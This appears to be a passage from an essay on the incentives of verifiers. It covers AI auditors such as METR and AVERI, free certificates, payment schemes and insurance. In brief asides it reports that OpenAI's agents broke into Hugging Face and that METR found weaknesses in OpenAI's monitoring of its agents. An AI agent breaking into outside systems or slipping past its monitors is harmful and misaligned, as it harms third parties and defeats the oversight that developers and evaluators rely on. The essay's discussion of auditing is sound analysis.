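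Developers also worry that an auditor who visits several of them will leak their secrets. In the summer of 2026, AVERI and Google tried to address this by evaluating Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure computing environment, so that Google never saw the test questions and AVERI never saw the weights, the numbers that make up the model. AVERI took no payment. MINT Research reports two limits: not all of Google's code could be inspected, and Google's own services helped to verify that the environment was secure. The method can protect both sides' secrets, but it doesn't determine what the public learns. In this case, AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and published no safety score.

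### METR inside Anthropic

METR avoids the usual conflict of interest in auditing, where the auditor is paid by the company it audits. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free access to their models. Most of its money comes from donations, which it doesn't accept from employees of the leading developers. It also receives public money from Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

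Between mid-August and late October 2026, a METR team equivalent to two or three full-time employees worked inside Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team held about 15 interviews with staff and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

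METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is reasonable, since the details might help competitors build dangerous systems sooner. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

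METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite and allowed that the company might already have passed that level. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

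In September, the writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not be one, because it had too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and close personal ties to the people it assessed. Accountants have to avoid many ties of the kind METR itself has disclosed: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of them.

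METR's published work answers part of this criticism. METR (2026) found in May that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the staff survey behind it. The criticism that METR lacks authority is stronger, because Anthropic can end the arrangement and METR can't force it to hand over documents. METR has the right to say when Anthropic has redacted something important, which makes heavy redaction embarrassing for the company but doesn't prevent it.

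After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and studied roughly 1,300 transcripts. According to MINT Research, the agreed terms excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. Under those terms, METR could describe what went wrong but not determine whether OpenAI could have prevented it during training.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

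Evaluators also depend on employees who know where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides of the dispute.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what the three had shared.

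The researchers said the company had put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

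Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. Without the messages, outsiders can't tell whether the rule was reasonable or whether OpenAI applied it fairly. The researchers also feared that the firings would discourage open disagreement about safety, which could happen even if OpenAI was right. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably tell an evaluator less. Still, METR published another study of OpenAI two weeks later, in which a METR employee and a colleague from another organisation found new weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its agents.

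Developers could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing on what staff may tell an evaluator. The Illinois law will protect certain safety employees who tell the state or other authorities about dangers, but a private nonprofit such as METR may not count as an authority.

### How website certificates became free

Verification makes a seller's claims more reliable, but a free alternative can make the product unnecessary. Website certificates are the best example in computer security. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right website and encrypt the connection. Sellers used to charge from about $10 to hundreds of dollars a year, and many small sites went without certificates.

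In November 2014 people from Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser), the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan announced Let's Encrypt, a free service that a new nonprofit would run. Cisco and Akamai were among its first sponsors, and Google later joined them. The service opened to the public in December 2015.

Let's Encrypt is cheap to run because the process is almost entirely automated. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt instructs it to place a random code at a particular address on the site. If the code appears there, this shows that the requester controls the site, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate. The program also renews the certificate before it expires. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued more than 538 million certificates, and its budget for that year was about $3.6 million.

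The share of pages that Firefox loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 40% in late 2015 to about 80% four years later. Free certificates account for only part of the rise, because Google's Chrome browser also began labelling unencrypted sites "not secure" in 2018.

Comodo, an established seller, applied to trademark the name "Let's Encrypt" and dropped the applications in 2016 after the nonprofit complained publicly. Symantec, another established seller, sold its certificate business to DigiCert in 2017 for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert. Google had already announced that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's certificates because the company had issued some improperly, so competition from free certificates was not the main cause of the sale. DigiCert and others still sell certificates that confirm a company's legal identity, along with support and software for managing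 thousands of certificates. Like the dentists in towns with fluoridated water, they lost some basic work and moved to other services.

Let's Encrypt and Direct File both replaced something people had paid for, but only Let's Encrypt survived. Its funders include browser makers and internet companies, which gain when people trust the web. Because it has many funders, certificate sellers had no single official or legislature to persuade. It needed browsers to accept its certificates, and IdenTrust, an existing certificate company, agreed to vouch for them from the start. Direct File depended on one agency, and a new government could close it.

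A free service can also fail in ways that a market of many sellers might not. In 2020 Let's Encrypt discovered a bug in its checks that affected about 3 million certificates. It left many of them in use past its own deadline because cancelling them would have disrupted the websites. Fraudsters can also get its certificates, because they prove only that someone controls a site. A visitor who takes the browser's padlock as a sign of honesty may be worse off than before.

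### Free tests for AI

Governments have made free tools for testing AI systems. Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect in May 2024, and Singapore offers a similar set of tools called AI Verify. Both are open source, so people could keep using them even if a government closed the institute that wrote them. They are better protected than Direct File was, and they give customers an alternative to Promptfoo, the testing tool OpenAI bought.

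These tools replace less of the paid market than free certificates did. A certificate completes the job, but after a test reveals a weakness in a model, the developer still has to repair it. Customers also need skill to choose the right tests, so companies can charge for help even when the software is free.

The institutes are publicly funded. Britain gave the forerunner of its institute £100 million in 2023, and the American one, part of the standards agency NIST, started with $10 million in 2024. Public funding means they don't need money from the developers they test, but governments can change their purpose. The Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name in 2025. Both institutes also relied at first on developers to share models voluntarily, and the American review process that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary too, according to Latham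 & Watkins.

### Paying for fewer problems

Buyers can also change what they pay for. Suppose a business has 50 security incidents a year and pays a specialist $10,000 to clean up after each one, and each cleanup costs the specialist $4,000. The specialist makes a profit of $300,000 a year and would lose half of it by preventing half the incidents. If the business paid a flat $500,000 a year instead, preventing half the incidents would save the specialist $100,000.

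| Payment | What the seller gains from prevention | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per incident | Nothing; it loses work | Report trivial or invented incidents |
| Flat fee | Lower costs | Do less work or overlook incidents |
| Payment for measured results | More income | Inflate the starting figure or hide later incidents |
| Prize | The prize, once | Build something that works only on the contest's tests |
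| Insurance | Fewer claims until prices adjust | Customers overstate their precautions; insurers exclude the worst risks |

Paying a reward for each software flaw found can attract worthless reports, even if nobody creates flaws to collect the fee. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, ended the project's rewards in January 2026 after people hoping to be paid wasted the maintainers' time with large numbers of such reports, many of them written with AI.

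A flat fee can make a cure attractive to its seller. In 2019 Louisiana agreed to pay a Gilead subsidiary a fixed amount over five years for as many hepatitis C drugs as its prisons and Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, could use. Gilead's income from the state no longer depended on the price of each course of treatment, and the state had a strong reason to treat more people. But Gilead had nothing more to gain from finding patients, so the state had to find them.

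Payment for results needs a reliable estimate of what would have happened otherwise. In Utah, the bank Goldman Sachs financed preschool places and earned money for each child who then avoided special education. A vocabulary test had marked 110 of the children as likely to need it, and only one received it in the first year. Experts told *The New York Times* in 2015 that the test had probably marked many children who would never have needed help. A company paid for preventing cyberattacks could similarly overstate its results by measuring them against an unusually bad year. A randomly chosen comparison group would give a better estimate, but customers in it would have to go without protection.

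Prizes can pay for a fix whose inventor couldn't earn much by selling it. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA concluded a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. The seven finalists found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted, and repaired 43. Team Atlanta won $4 million. DARPA also wanted the finalists to publish their systems, so the prize helped produce a free tool. However, a prize doesn't pay anyone to maintain that tool afterwards. Planted flaws may also be easier to repair than natural ones.

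Michael Kremer, whose work with Snyder explains why a vaccine may earn less than a drug, also helped develop a reward that continues after the invention. In 2009, donors promised to spend $1.5 billion topping up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries. Makers earned the money only by supplying doses that those countries wanted.

### What insurers gain and lose

An insurer has a direct reason to want fewer incidents, since it pays for them. The 1,000 businesses in the invented example together expect to lose $10 million a year to attacks. An insurer that charges 20% more than expected claims collects $12 million and keeps $2 million. If it then persuades its customers to take precautions that prevent 40% of attacks, it saves $4 million that year.

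Competition would soon push prices down to match the lower risk. The insurer would then collect $7.2 million a year, pay $6 million in claims and keep $1.2 million, $800,000 less than before. After five years, the lower profits would have cancelled out the original saving. Some customers might also stop buying insurance once attacks became rare. An insurer therefore wants its own customers to be careful, but it can lose business if the danger disappears altogether.

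Customers can avoid this conflict by owning the insurer. Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, made his mill safer from fire, but his insurer refused to lower his premium. In 1835 he and other mill owners formed a mutual insurance company, in which any money left after claims belonged to the policyholders. They therefore gained from fewer fires both as insurers and as mill owners.

Insurance can sustain ransomware attacks when paying the ransom costs less than repairing the damage. In 2019 the insurer of Lake City, Florida, covered most of a ransom of about $460,000, and the city paid $10,000. Paying made sense for the city and perhaps for the insurer, but it gave the attackers money and a reason to target other insured cities.

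AI insurers also need to know how risky a system is before they can set a price. The Decoder suggests that insurers and business customers could push developers to get outside audits even if no law requires them. An insurer that can't measure the risk may refuse to cover it. By late 2025, several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies.

### Do verifiers need the risk to last?

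Organisations that check AI systems also earn income from the risk. AllMind AI's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* lists the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, and Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, among AVERI's donors. AVERI endorsed the Illinois law that will require developers to buy audits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outsiders should inspect training as well as finished models, and intends to do this itself. Each may be right, and gaining from a risk without prolonging it is only the first grade of conduct.

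Who funds a verifier affects which mistake it is likely to make. A verifier paid by developers has a reason to play down the danger, as Gujarat's auditors did, while one that depends on worried donors has a reason to exaggerate it, because those donors might give to something else if they stopped worrying. The field also relies on a few large donors. Coefficient Giving, for example, supports AVERI and gave $22.7 million in October 2026 to a research group that measures AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

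The nonprofit FAR.AI charges AI companies for its services to avoid subsidising them, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. METR's free work saves money for Anthropic, a very rich company. But if METR charged Anthropic, it would risk losing a client.

Some evidence suggests that METR doesn't simply tell donors what would alarm them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public could test verifiers more thoroughly if verifiers published numerical forecasts and someone else later compared these with what happened. A verifier that exaggerated the danger year after year would then have a visible record of false alarms.

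### Expiry dates for mandates

A rule that requires audits, watermarks or age checks creates customers who may have to keep paying for them after a cheaper fix appears. Giving the rule an expiry date makes legislators decide again whether it is worth keeping.

Such dates have had mixed results. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government promised to share insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. Insurers and property owners lobbied to keep the programme, and by 2019 Congress had extended it four times, most recently until the end of 2027. But in its reviews Congress also raised the total losses needed before the government would pay, from $50 million in 2006 to $200 million in 2020, so insurers now carry more of the risk.

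Many American workers need a licence to practise their occupation, and state reviews have rarely ended these requirements. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general law requiring regular reviews of state agencies, and dozens of states followed. The economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in about 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Members of a licensed trade have much more to gain from attending a review hearing than any one customer does.

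An automatic expiry date also helps companies that want to escape a duty. Supporters of an audit law would have to win the vote again every few years, while a developer that disliked audits would only have to block the renewal. For duties that limit a danger, it would be safer to require a review but keep the rule in force unless legislators repeal it. Automatic expiry suits rules that make people buy a particular product, such as an identity check, because the seller would have to show that nothing free or less intrusive would work.
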